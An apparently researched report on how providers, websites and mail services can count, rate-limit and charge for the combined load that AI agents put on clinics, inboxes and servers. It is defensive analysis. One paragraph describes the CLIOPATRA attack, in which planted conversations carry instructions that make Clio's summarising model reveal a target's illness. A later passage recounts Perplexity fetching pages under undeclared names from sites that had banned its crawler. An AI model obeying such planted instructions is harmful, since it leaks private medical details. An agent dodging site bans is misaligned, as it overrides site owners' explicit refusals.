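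Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Tamkin and colleagues excluded these accounts even when they used Clio for safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise in which the customer stores the activity data in its own cloud account and automated systems check it for misuse. It entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

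This arrangement suits a company that wants to know whether someone has stolen its password, but it is less suited to the clinic. If 40 companies each have agents that phone the clinic ten times, each company's logs show only ten of the 400 calls. The provider could still get the total without keeping any conversations. It could add 1 to the right boxes as each request passes through, or have each customer send only its boxes. Customers would have to agree to that, and some would see even a count as a breach of what they had paid for.

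The provider sees nothing when people run a model on their own computers. In a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that anyone can use a freely downloadable model without its developer's oversight. They put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and an agent doesn't need the best model to phone a clinic.

The same harm may also come from several providers' agents at once. If the 400 calls are split evenly among five providers, each sees only 80, which is below the alarm level of 120. Sharing counts would fix this but would raise other problems, which a later section covers.

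### What privacy protections cost

A leaked list of the clinics, lawyers and charities that people's agents contact could do serious damage. The usual protection is to report only on groups above a minimum size. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, so an analyst sees only what many people have in common.

Minimums that hide small groups of users also hide victims contacted by too few accounts. With a minimum of 50 accounts, a provider would see the clinic's 400 callers but not the roughly 40 emails that Jeff Sebo got from iLands agents in a week, even if each email had come from a different account. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future studies with outside researchers. That makes sense for published research, but it would hide even more of these cases.

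Minimum group sizes also protect less than they seem to. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and planted conversations written to land in the same group as the target's. If the minimum was 50, the attacker planted 49, so the group appeared only if the target's conversation joined it. The planted text also included instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. The attack revealed the illness of up to 65% of targets, and the attacker almost never named the wrong one.

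Anthropic considers such planting possible but far too difficult for what it would gain, because an attacker wouldn't know a study's questions or when it was sampling conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks with the results of three outside studies and couldn't identify anyone. But that audit assumed an outsider working only from published data. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an audit should assume a stronger attacker, and that only formal guarantees are sufficient.

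The main formal guarantee is differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy. Cohen and colleagues achieve this by limiting how many keywords each conversation can contribute, adding random noise to each keyword's count, and dropping keywords whose noisy count is below a threshold. With a small ε, they get broader topics and lose the detail.

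This protection barely distorts the clinic's count. Suppose each user can add at most one call to one destination a day, and ε is 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the provider might see 398 or 401 instead of 400. The noise would also defeat a snooper who made 49 calls to an addiction clinic to see whether a neighbour's call was the fiftieth. More frequent updates need more noise. If a user could appear in each of eight hourly counts, the same overall guarantee would need about eight times the noise, or a standard deviation of 11 on a count of 50, which is still accurate enough for an alert.

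Clio's privacy rules are another obstacle, because Tamkin and colleagues treat anything that could identify a 15-person business as private. The ordinary version would therefore remove the clinic's name, the one detail an alert must include. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. That is reasonable when the aim is to ban a spammer, but helping an overloaded clinic requires a record that names the clinic and none of the callers.

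Some people would object even to that, because the provider has to examine every call to build the count. A system that counts calls to an abortion clinic could later log the callers if the company changed its policy or a court ordered it to. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive, and the civil-society experts they consulted raised the question of government access. The boxes of a count-min sketch contain no names or phone numbers, which gives some protection, but anyone who has the boxes and the scrambling rules can look up a phone number they already know. The scrambled user identifiers could also confirm that a particular person called. A provider should at least change the scrambling rules daily and delete the old ones.

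### Why counts need complaints

Even a perfect count of agents' calls doesn't measure harm. One clinic may welcome 400 calls because it has empty appointments and an automated phone line, while another may struggle with 30. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's basic limits, since Clio covers conversations but not their effects in the world. Clinic staff know about the harm but can't see where it comes from. A complaint lets the provider connect the harm to its own records. If the clinic reports that agents blocked its line on Monday morning, the provider can look up the number, find 400 calls where there are usually 12, and treat the complaint as more than one person's frustration.

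A recipient may not know where to complain, and some people blamed the wrong organisation for the email to Rob Pike. An agent could give a contact address or a reference code in each email or at the start of each call. The provider could use the code to find the operator and the run without revealing the user's identity to the recipient.

Email already has a similar reporting system. When people mark a message as spam, some mailbox companies pass the report back to the sender, and Google tells bulk senders to keep their reported spam rate below 0.3%. The same measure would mislead a provider about the clinic, which received all 400 calls. If the clinic complained once, the rate would be 0.25%, which looks acceptable even though every recipient complained. Dividing complaints by the number of recipients, rather than the number of calls, would be better.

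Complaints are a biased sample, like the reports about iLands, so the provider could also contact a random sample of the places its agents call most and ask about problems. If ten out of 50 clinics said they had stopped answering unknown numbers, the provider would learn about a harm that those clinics might never have reported. A business could also invent complaints to get a competitor's agents blocked, but the provider can use its call counts to check whether the calls happened.

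## How would a provider limit the total that its agents do?

A provider that finds 400 agents phoning one small clinic can warn the operators, but the clinic's line will stay busy until they respond. A rate limit, which caps how many times agents may do a given thing in a set period, works immediately. The provider's system checks the cap before it passes on each tool call and holds back any call that would exceed it.

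Engineers often enforce such a cap with a token bucket, an algorithm from computer networking. (Its tokens are permits to act and have nothing to do with the tokens that iLands agents spend.) A bucket holds at most B permits and refills at r permits an hour. When an agent wants to act, the system follows three steps:

1. Add the permits that have built up since the last check, without going above B.
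2. If the bucket holds at least one permit, remove one and let the act go ahead.
3. Otherwise, refuse the act or make it wait for the next permit.

The system stores only two numbers for each bucket, the permits left and the time of the last check. Agents act fastest when they use up a full bucket at once and then use each new permit as it arrives, so they can perform at most B + rT acts in any period of T hours. A simpler rule, such as 48 calls a day with the count restarting at midnight, would allow 48 calls at 11.59pm and another 48 two minutes later.

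### What should the limit count?

The choice of what to count matters much more than the choice of rate-limiting algorithm. Suppose a provider has a million users and lets each user's agent make five calls a day. The agents could make five million calls to the same restaurant in a day without breaking the limit. If the provider instead limits calls to the restaurant's number, using a token bucket that holds five calls and refills at two an hour, its agents can call the restaurant at most 5 + 2 × 24 = 53 times in the first 24 hours, however many users the provider has.

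| Limit counted per | Harm it suits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User | One person's agents holding several spare appointments | A million users making one call each |
| Agent | A faulty agent requesting one page thousands of times | A user who starts many agents |
| Operator | A mass mailing split among thousands of agents | Several operators' agents contacting the same place |
| Destination, such as a phone number or website | A jammed phone line or an overloaded server | One person with several addresses |
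| Recipient, meaning the person or business behind the destinations | Repeated pitches to one well-known person | A little unwanted contact with everybody |

Limits per destination suit harms that involve a threshold or congestion, because those harms depend on how much arrives in one place. A limit of one unsolicited email per recipient per month would have cut the 40 or so emails that Jeff Sebo got in a week to one. But limits per destination don't prevent a gradual loss of trust. If agents make 10,000 sales calls to 10,000 homes, each home gets only one, and people may still stop answering unknown numbers. Preventing that requires a cap on the total number of sales calls from an operator or from the whole fleet. A provider can combine these limits by keeping a bucket of permits for each one and requiring an agent to take a permit from every relevant bucket before it acts.

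The right size for a bucket depends on how much the recipient can handle. The clinic's two receptionists can answer 30 four-minute calls an hour. If the provider leaves half of that capacity for other callers, it can set r at 15 calls an hour. With a burst of five, the clinic then gets at most 125 agent calls between 8am and 4pm. But the provider usually has to estimate the clinic's capacity.

Google deals with a similar problem when it crawls websites. According to Google's *Optimize your crawl budget*, every site starts with the same conservative limit. Google raises the limit if there is more to crawl and the site keeps responding well, and lowers it if the site slows down, returns errors or signals that it is getting too many requests. The limit is on the total time that the server holds connections open for Google. This reflects the burden on the site better than a count of requests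 does, because a slow page uses more of the limit than a fast one. All of Google's crawlers share the limit, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Its Crawl Budget Doc* (2026) notes, so heavy crawling for one product leaves less for the others.

This method has two weaknesses. Google treats each hostname as a separate site, so if a company runs its shop and blog under different hostnames on one server, Google sets two limits for one machine. Google also says it aims to crawl as many pages as it can without overwhelming the server. Such a limit can prevent an outage but still let the crawler use up the spare capacity that a site needs for a sudden surge of readers. The method is also harder to copy for phone calls, and especially for email, where the sender gets few signs of overload.

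### Doing the same errands with fewer contacts

Before refusing anyone, a provider can look for unnecessary acts. If all 400 agents are calling to find out whether the clinic is still taking new patients, one call can get the answer for all of them. Booking is different because each patient needs a separate appointment, though one call could perhaps arrange several.

Google does some of this deduplication. It says its automated system for phoning businesses on customers' behalf limits the number of calls "for the same info" and avoids calling late at night or early in the morning. Google doesn't publish the limit. How long a provider can reuse an answer depends on the question. A shop's price may hold for a day, while the wait for a restaurant table changes within minutes. If customers asked about one restaurant's wait every minute for three hours, a provider that called each time would make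 180 calls. Reusing each answer for ten minutes would reduce this to 18, and no customer would get an answer more than ten minutes old.

Providers can share web pages in the same way. The agent looking for a cheap flight made 1,680 searches on each airline's site in a week. If 1,000 agents want the same flights and their provider runs each search once an hour for all of them, each airline gets 1,680 searches instead of 1.68 million. The reduction is smaller if people want different flights, and the provider can't share pages that depend on who has logged in. Crawlers already avoid some repeat work. When a site reports that a page hasn't changed, Google reuses its stored copy. OpenAI says it may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site allows both.

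Email is harder to deduplicate. The letters to Sebo differed in their text, so the sender's system would have to compare recipients and purposes. iLands said in September that it was considering deduplication across agents. Even with a good system, the first agent to write would use up the recipient's allowance and block a later agent that had a much better reason to write.

For recipients who want no contact at all, a provider can keep a do-not-contact list that all its agents have to check. A business can opt out of Google's automated calls by telling the caller "Please stop calling my business" or by changing its profile settings. Those settings have one switch for "bookings and inquiries from customers", so a restaurant that wants bookings but not price questions apparently has to accept or refuse both. A separate switch covers Google's calls and texts to check opening hours and stock.

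Such a list works only if it is maintained. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Turns On Assistant Calls For Local Businesses After Opting Out* (2019), Carolyn Hajnasiewicz, who helps businesses appear in local search results, said she had opted about 200 locations out of Google's automated calls by hand, and that about a week later all of them were opted in again. This is a single report from seven years ago, but it shows how easily a software change could undo thousands of refusals without anyone noticing.

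Random delays help when many agents would otherwise act in the same second. If 10,000 agents are waiting for a clinic to release 500 appointments, spreading their requests over ten minutes gives the site about 17 a second. Waiting does no harm to a user who only wants to check a price, but a user who wants an appointment may lose it to somebody whose agent didn't wait. The provider could instead draw 500 users at random and send only their requests, which reduces the traffic by 95% and gives its own users equal chances. It should probably draw fewer than 500, so that some appointments are left for people who book by hand.

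A provider can also ask users to confirm before an agent contacts many people. Google does this for its calls, according to Search Engine Journal. Confirmation catches misunderstandings, such as an agent that takes "some quotes" to mean 50. It does less when users want what the agent is about to do, because confirming takes only a click. A better version for the removal errand might list ten firms with only three ticked, and state that each quote takes a firm about ten minutes. Many users would leave the list as it is. Neither approach works for agents that run without a user to ask, like most of those on iLands.

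### Who gets the permits?

Even after removing duplicates, a provider may have more requests than permits. Suppose all 400 of the clinic's callers want to book for themselves, and the limit allows 125 calls that day. Getting through that day is worth $50 to each of the 100 callers with an urgent matter and $10 to each of the other 300.

The simplest rule is first come, first served. If speed is unrelated to need, the average permit is worth $20 to the person who gets it, and all 125 are worth $2,500. A lottery gives the same total value without a race to ask first. It has to give each user one ticket, because a ticket for every request would reward people for running more agents.

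Putting urgent callers first would raise the total to $5,250, but if everyone claims to be urgent, it falls back to $2,500. One compromise is to give each user a few urgent requests a year. If 60 of the 300 routine callers use one for this call, 160 people compete for the 125 permits, and the total is about $4,375. This is much better than a plain lottery, but it is hard on people with a chronic illness, who could use up their urgent requests for the year by March.

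Payment is another way to make people reveal how much they want something. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One gives way and is paid in a virtual currency, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. If everyone started with the same amount, the payments would depend more on people's priorities than on their wealth. Users still wouldn't be equal, though. The paper cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and the best assistants may well cost more.

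With real money, a rich person with a routine question can outbid a poor person with an urgent one. Selling permits also gives the provider a bad reason to choose a particular limit. Suppose the most that each of the 400 users would pay for a call is spread evenly between nothing and $20. If the provider sells n permits at a single price, it can charge about $20 × (1 − n/400) for each:

| Permits sold | Price | Provider's revenue |
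|---|---|---|
| 125 | $13.75 | $1,719 |
| 200 | $10 | $2,000 |
| 300 | $5 | $1,500 |

Revenue is highest at 200 permits, however many calls the clinic can handle. A provider that cared only about revenue would overload a clinic with room for 125 calls. At a clinic with room for 300, it would turn away 100 people whom the receptionists could have helped.

Google already charges for something similar. *More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search* (Stein, 2025) announced automated calls to local businesses for all Search users in the United States, with "higher limits" for people who pay for its AI Pro and AI Ultra subscriptions. TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* notes that Google didn't say what the limits were. The limits apply to each user, so a subscriber's extra calls don't necessarily reduce the number that other users can make. But businesses have more calls to answer and get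 no share of the subscription. If a provider also capped the total number of calls to each business, every extra call for a subscriber could leave one fewer for everyone else.

### Whose capacity do providers protect?

The rate limits that model providers publish for developers mostly protect the providers' own computers. They typically cap how many requests a customer can send to a model each minute and how much text the model reads and writes. These caps do little to protect third parties, because a developer can make one request, get one email back and use ordinary software to send it to 500 people.

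On their pages about crawlers, the companies mention websites' interests but usually give no numerical limit. Anthropic says it tries to be "thoughtful about how quickly we crawl the same domains". It also supports Crawl-delay, a line that a site can add to its robots.txt file to ask a bot to wait between requests. A delay of one second still allows 86,400 requests a day. OpenAI gives no limit per site on its page for site owners, and warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to visits triggered by a user's question. Those visits increase as people delegate more. Anthropic, however, lets sites use robots.txt to refuse them. Both companies may have stricter limits that they don't publish.

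Google is the clearest exception, since its limits on crawling and on repeated calls are both meant to protect others. It has a commercial reason to be careful, because many of the businesses it phones also buy its adverts. Its limits on calls are about to matter more. On the day Google made Gemini's calls free in six countries, *Google's Ask Maps Starts Finding Appointments & Calling Businesses* (Southern, 2026) reported that a feature of Google Maps was also starting to phone local businesses.

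In Google's published example of a Gemini call, as Rosenberg describes it, a customer wants a car serviced early on a Friday. Gemini phones the two nearest dealerships at the same time and books one appointment in less than five minutes. The customer is happy, but the other dealership has answered a call that led to no booking.

Google's method of choosing businesses could also concentrate the calls on a few of them. A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Journal in 2025 that its Search feature contacts businesses according to the usual local search rankings. If 1,000 people in a city ask for dog-grooming prices and the system phones the top five groomers each time, each of those five could get 1,000 calls while the sixth gets none. Sharing answers between users would prevent most of these calls. For requests that need separate calls, a limit per business could send the excess to groomers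 further down the list, some of whom would welcome the work.

### When a limit does harm

A limit can also block a call that somebody badly needs, such as a call to a pharmacy for someone about to run out of insulin. Suppose agents' calls to the pharmacy arrive at random, day and night, at an average of one an hour. A bucket with a burst of five and a refill of two an hour would refuse about one call in 460, assuming that nobody tries again. If the average rose to two an hour, the same as the refill rate, the bucket would refuse about one call in ten, because the calls sometimes bunch together.

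The refill rate should therefore be well above ordinary demand, and some phone numbers, such as emergency and crisis lines, may need no limit at all. An agent that can't get a permit should immediately tell its user and give them the number, since they can still make the call themselves. This doesn't help much if they use an agent because speaking on the phone is difficult, so the provider could reserve one permit in each bucket for people who have registered that need.

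Evasion is mainly a problem for limits on the sending side. Someone who reaches a limit per user can open another account, and a large operator can split itself into ten small ones. Neither method gets around a limit per destination, because every account draws on the same bucket. But a limit per destination works properly only alongside a limit per user. Otherwise, a rival restaurant could have its agents take all 53 permits on the first day and 48 a day after that, and no other customer's agent would get through. If each user could take only one of a restaurant's permits a day, the rival would need dozens of accounts.

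Providers may also worry that users will leave for a rival with looser limits. This risk depends on the kind of act. When 400 agents phone the clinic on one day, at least 160 never reach a receptionist, so a provider that spreads the calls over four days, at up to 125 a day, may serve its own users better. But an agent that emails more removal firms gets its user more quotes. Competition is therefore likely to weaken limits on email sooner than limits on calls, at least where one provider's agents make most of the calls.

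The hardest objection to answer is that these limits give a private company power over who can reach a business. A limit of two calls an hour might suit a restaurant with one waiter but ruin a taxi firm. A provider that also sells a booking service would gain from setting the limit on phone calls too low. Google already has some of this discretion when it limits how much it crawls a site. A site can ask for less crawling, but to get more it has to add servers or offer content that Google values more highly.

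Letting recipients choose their own limits would meet much of the objection, but most will never look at the setting, so the default will apply to them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019) reported that Google had switched its automated calls on for businesses by default, which annoyed some people who manage business listings. Google's current settings let a business turn calls on or off, but not limit them to ten a day. A provider could let a verified business set its own limit and tell it how many calls the limit had held back. Without that figure, a taxi firm whose phone has gone quiet can't tell whether it has lost customers or reached the default limit.

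## How can recipients and websites limit or charge for agent traffic?

The people and websites that agents contact can also set limits. Email services have done this for their users for years, and the Gmail and Yahoo rules for bulk senders are the clearest example that works at scale.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts all messages from the same primary domain together, so a shop that sends 2,500 from its main domain and 2,500 from a promotions subdomain reaches the threshold. A sender that reaches it once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

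Bulk senders have to prove which domain their email comes from. Under a standard called SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. Under DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and Gmail checks the signature against a key the owner has published. DMARC checks that the domain verified this way matches the one in the address the reader sees, since a fraudster could otherwise pass SPF and DKIM with one domain while displaying another. Marketing emails also need a one-click unsubscribe option, and Google recommends acting on requests within 48 hours.

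Under the last rule, a sender should keep the share of its messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Rates above 0.1% make delivery to the inbox less likely. A sender above 0.3% also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until its rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. In November 2025, Gmail began enforcing its requirements more strictly, including by rejecting messages.

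Yahoo has similar rules but declines in its *FAQs* to give a volume threshold, which makes it harder for senders to stay just below one. Like some other mailbox companies, it passes spam reports back to senders who enrol. Its complaint limit is also 0.3%, and Resend's *How to avoid Yahoo's spam folder* explains that Yahoo divides complaints by the number of messages that reached the inbox. If 10,000 emails draw 15 complaints but half the emails went to the spam folder, the rate is 0.3%, not 0.15%.

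### Adding up small complaints

Recipients can report an email as spam with one click and no explanation. The email may have taken three seconds of the person's time, too little for anyone judging a single agent run to notice, but Gmail adds up the reports against each sender. If a domain sends 10,000 emails a day, a complaint rate of 0.1% produces about 10 reports and a rate of 0.3% about 30. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so one day of reports is enough to distinguish the two rates without anyone deciding which emails were at fault.

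This needs a lot of email. A domain that sends 100 messages a day takes more than three months to send 10,000, and one spam report in a day puts that day's rate at 1%. Google's Postmaster Tools dashboards may also leave out data for days when a sender sends little email, for privacy reasons.

Also, limiting the complaint rate restrains the average harm per email but not the total harm. If the domain goes from 10,000 emails a day to 100,000 and its rate stays at 0.09%, it annoys ten times as many people and is still within the rules.

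Counting email by domain may be the most useful part of Gmail's bulk-sender rules for limiting agent traffic. If all the iLands agents write from one domain, Gmail can treat them as one sender even though their letters are worded differently. At one email a week each, October's 77,508 agents would send about 11,000 a day, and the company would be a bulk sender if nearly half of those went to personal Gmail accounts. One-click unsubscribe suits agents less well, because Google requires removal only from the mailing list behind the message. If each agent counted as its own list, a recipient might have to unsubscribe thousands of times. Counting by domain also largely misses agents that write from their users' own accounts, since each user sends only a few emails and millions of unrelated people share gmail.com.

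The published results concern authentication. Valimail, which sells email authentication, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that Google credits the rules with a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. These figures measure whether senders identify themselves, not how much unwanted email arrives. An operator of agents can easily pass these checks, but complaint counting would be useless without them because anyone could send spam under someone else's domain.

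### Asking bots to stay away

Websites have relied on robots.txt, a 1994 convention in which a site publishes a file listing the pages that bots should not visit. The list can apply to every bot or to particular ones by name, but nothing enforces it. A bot complies only if its developer has programmed it to download the file, find the lines that apply and follow them.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested how many bots do. They changed the file on one of Duke University's busier websites every two weeks. After a baseline version with almost no restrictions, they asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then limited most of them to one section of the site, then banned most of them altogether. (Eight bots, nearly all from search engines, kept their access throughout.) The table gives the share of requests that complied:

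| Kind of bot | 30-second wait | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The 62% figure overstates compliance, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before the file specified that delay. Compliance with the ban varied widely by bot. GPTBot and ClaudeBot, the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic, complied fully, while ByteDance's Bytespider complied in 3% of its requests. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites another study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed.

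Agents may comply with robots.txt less often than these crawlers. The figures for AI assistants match those for one bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks a question. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to these visits, so the 100% figure may be out of date. Headless browsers, which software runs without displaying a window, complied least. Most of those in the study were probably scrapers, but many agents that interact with websites also use headless browsers.

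The file also takes effect too slowly to help a site that is already failing. Between a quarter and a third of the bots never requested it during a given test, and fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week.

### Refusing requests and checking who sent them

A server can refuse a request with a status code. The code 403 means that the visitor may not have the page, and 429 means that it has made too many requests. A 429 response can include the number of seconds to wait before trying again. Sites typically count requests per internet address, using something like the token bucket described earlier, and refuse the excess. Refusing a request takes far less work than producing a page of search results. Some sites publish their limits, as Wikimedia does for its APIs, so that developers can build agents that stay within them.

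Internet addresses are a poor guide to who is visiting a site. Suppose a site allows 60 requests a minute from each address. A provider that runs 1,000 agents behind ten addresses gets 600 requests a minute, less than one per agent, while a scraper that rents connections through 100,000 home computers gets six million.

Counting requests by bot name is unreliable, because the name is only a line of text that the bot includes in its request. Any program can call itself Googlebot and get Googlebot's privileges, and the real Googlebot may be blamed for what the impostor does. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the rule-breaking they saw to such impostors. Known companies can also leave their names off. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) recounts how Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its declared crawler.

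A group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, is working on a remedy called Web Bot Auth. In September 2026 it adopted a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Under the draft, an agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address of the public key. The signature covers at least the site's name and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can then count, limit or block requests by the provider's address. An impostor who copies the address can't produce a matching signature without the secret key.

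A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address, but not that the agent is well behaved or that a real user sent it. An operator with a bad reputation can also switch to a new address. Meunier and Major accept these limitations because they designed the system for honest bots that want sites to recognise them. A site can encourage bots to sign by giving unsigned visitors a much lower limit, though a bot that looks like an ordinary browser will be hard to tell from a person.

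If most agents signed their requests, a website could add up thousands of small acts by one sender, much as Gmail does. But Gmail can draw on complaints from a very large number of inboxes, while a small website has only its own log. The draft gives sites no way to share their assessments of an agent. Cloudflare can combine evidence from many sites because more than 20% of the web is behind its network, so a few large companies may end up judging agents for everyone else.

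### Puzzles and the people they keep out

Some sites make unfamiliar visitors do a small computation instead of trying to identify them. Xe Iaso, a software developer, released a program called Anubis in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's server, and many open-source projects now use it. Before showing a page, Anubis requires the browser to find a number that, when combined with a given text and put through a scrambling function, produces a result starting with several zeros. The only known method is to try one number after another. If the result has to start with four zeros in base 16, this takes an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, tries, while the site can check the answer in one. The browser then gets a cookie that lets it return for some time without solving another puzzle.

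The computation Anubis requires is a weak deterrent. A computer that makes a million tries a second finishes in about 0.07 seconds, and a crawler could then load thousands of pages on one cookie. Anubis works mainly because many simple scrapers don't run JavaScript or keep cookies, so they never get past the puzzle. An agent that operates a real browser does both, so it gets in as easily as a person.

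The puzzle may take many seconds on an old phone, and it can shut out readers who turn off JavaScript for security. CAPTCHAs, the older alternative, require visitors to read distorted text or pick out pictures, which is hard for many people with poor sight. Kim and colleagues note that recent AI can solve CAPTCHAs easily, so a site that relies on them may admit agents while turning away some human readers. Blocking agents outright also harms people who use one because a site's forms don't work with their screen reader.

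Longpre and colleagues, cited by Chowdhury, audited 14,000 web domains and warned that publishers reacting to commercial crawlers were also blocking archives and researchers, because robots.txt cannot distinguish one purpose from another. In August 2025, Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, saying that AI companies had been copying Reddit posts from it.

### Why a cap on each submitter may not cap the total

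Even when a recipient can identify every sender, limiting each one may do little to reduce the total. arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before peer review, learned this in October 2026. In September it had received 40,363 papers, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and these had led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Volunteer moderators check the submissions. Before AI tools, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and the moderators dealt with them individually.

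From 1 October, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, and nobody may have more than three papers under consideration at once (Avasthi, 2026). Submissions still rose about 4% from September, to a record 42,152 in October (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

At two papers each, 21,076 submitters could reach that total, and the cap doesn't limit the number of submitters. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as telescoper (2026) predicted large collaborations would. The cap may still have had some effect, since October is often busier than September and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. It also stops one prolific submitter from taking up a large share of the moderators' time, which helps even if the total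 keeps rising.

A cap on total submissions would protect the moderators, but arXiv would have to choose which papers to turn away. Avasthi objects that the existing limit ties the pace of science to volunteers' available hours. Under that limit, a researcher whose AI tools and automated lab produce four good results a month has to hold two back.

Limits per identity are even weaker against agents, because an operator can create new accounts and domains much more easily than a scientist can find new co-authors. A price for each act avoids this weakness, because an operator pays the same to send 1,000 emails from one account as to send 100 from each of ten accounts.

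### Charging for the harm

A Pigouvian charge is equal to the harm that an act does to others. Economists named it after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. Suppose 1,000 agents could each send one email that takes up 14 cents' worth of its recipient's time. The email's expected value to the agent's principal is one cent for 600 of the agents, 10 cents for 300, and a dollar for 100.

| Charge per email | Emails sent | Value to principals | Cost of recipients' time | Net value |
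|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $136 | $140 | −$4 |
| 14 cents | 100 | $100 | $14 | $86 |
| $1.50 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With no charge, the emails do slightly more harm than good. A charge of 14 cents per email stops the 900 that aren't worth a recipient's time and leaves the 100 that are. The net value excludes the charge because it only transfers money. If the recipients get the $14 collected on the remaining 100 emails, it exactly pays for their time. A charge of $1.50 per email stops the worthwhile emails too.

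A developer who wants to penalise an agent for each message has to estimate what strangers' time is worth, which is one of the hardest steps. Letting recipients set the price avoids this step, because they already have a fair idea of what their own time is worth. But it also gives them a reason to set the price too high, especially if they have something that agents can't get elsewhere.

When the harm comes from congestion, the right charge depends on the load. In the earlier queueing example, a flat price set correctly for a half-full server is about 5,000 times too low when the server is almost full.

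### Postage for email

In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that sending an email should require computing time instead of money. The sender's computer would have to solve a moderately hard puzzle based on the message, the recipient and the time. At ten seconds per puzzle, someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but one computer could send only 8,640 emails a day. Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, uses the kind of puzzle that Anubis later adopted. A typical solution, called a stamp, takes about a million tries to make and one to check. It contains the recipient's address and the date so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

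Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that such puzzles would fail. They estimated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to stop spammers who solve puzzles on hijacked computers, and got similar answers. Using data from a large internet provider, they found that a puzzle that hard would also stop significant numbers of legitimate senders. At ten seconds per puzzle, for example, a spammer with 10,000 hijacked computers can send 86 million emails a day, while a charity with one computer needs almost 12 days to email 100,000 supporters.

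Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that puzzles could work if senders with bad reputations got harder ones. They may well be right, but this requires reliable data on senders' reputations, and a service that has such data can already filter out much of the spam.

The argument against puzzles is even stronger for agents. If a cloud processor costs four cents an hour, ten seconds of its time costs about a hundredth of a cent. To cost the sender 14 cents, a puzzle would have to keep that processor busy for three and a half hours, and an old laptop would take much longer to solve it. The work is also wasted, since nobody receives the 14 cents.

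Refundable bonds deal with several of these problems. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed in the 2000s that a stranger who wants to reach someone should put up a small sum, which the recipient can keep if the message was a waste of time. Suppose the bond is 50 cents. A sender whose emails are welcome nine times in ten loses an average of five cents per email, while one whose emails are welcome one time in 50 loses 49 cents. Senders usually know more than recipients about what is in a message, and the bond gives them a reason to use that knowledge when deciding whether to send it.

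Some recipients would keep every bond, which is fair if strangers can choose whether to write to them, but not if an employer does it to job applicants. A bond scheme also needs a cheap way to move small sums, and email has never had one that everybody uses. The closest widely used system is probably LinkedIn's InMail, which gives paying members a limited number of messages to strangers and returns the credit if the recipient responds within 90 days. If the recipient doesn't respond, LinkedIn keeps the money and the recipient gets none of it.

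### Paying to load a page

Charging is easier on the web, because a site can hold back a page until the visitor pays. The HTTP status code for this, 402 "Payment Required", has existed since the 1990s, but few sites used it until recently. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (July 2025) announced a system that lets a site admit, block or charge each AI crawler it recognises. A crawler that has to pay gets a 402 response, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

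A charge like this could work for agents as Pigou intended. If the airlines in the earlier example charged what each search costs them, the user whose agent made 33,600 searches for one ticket would owe $33.60. Checking once a day instead of once an hour would reduce the charge to $1.40, and most people would probably choose that.

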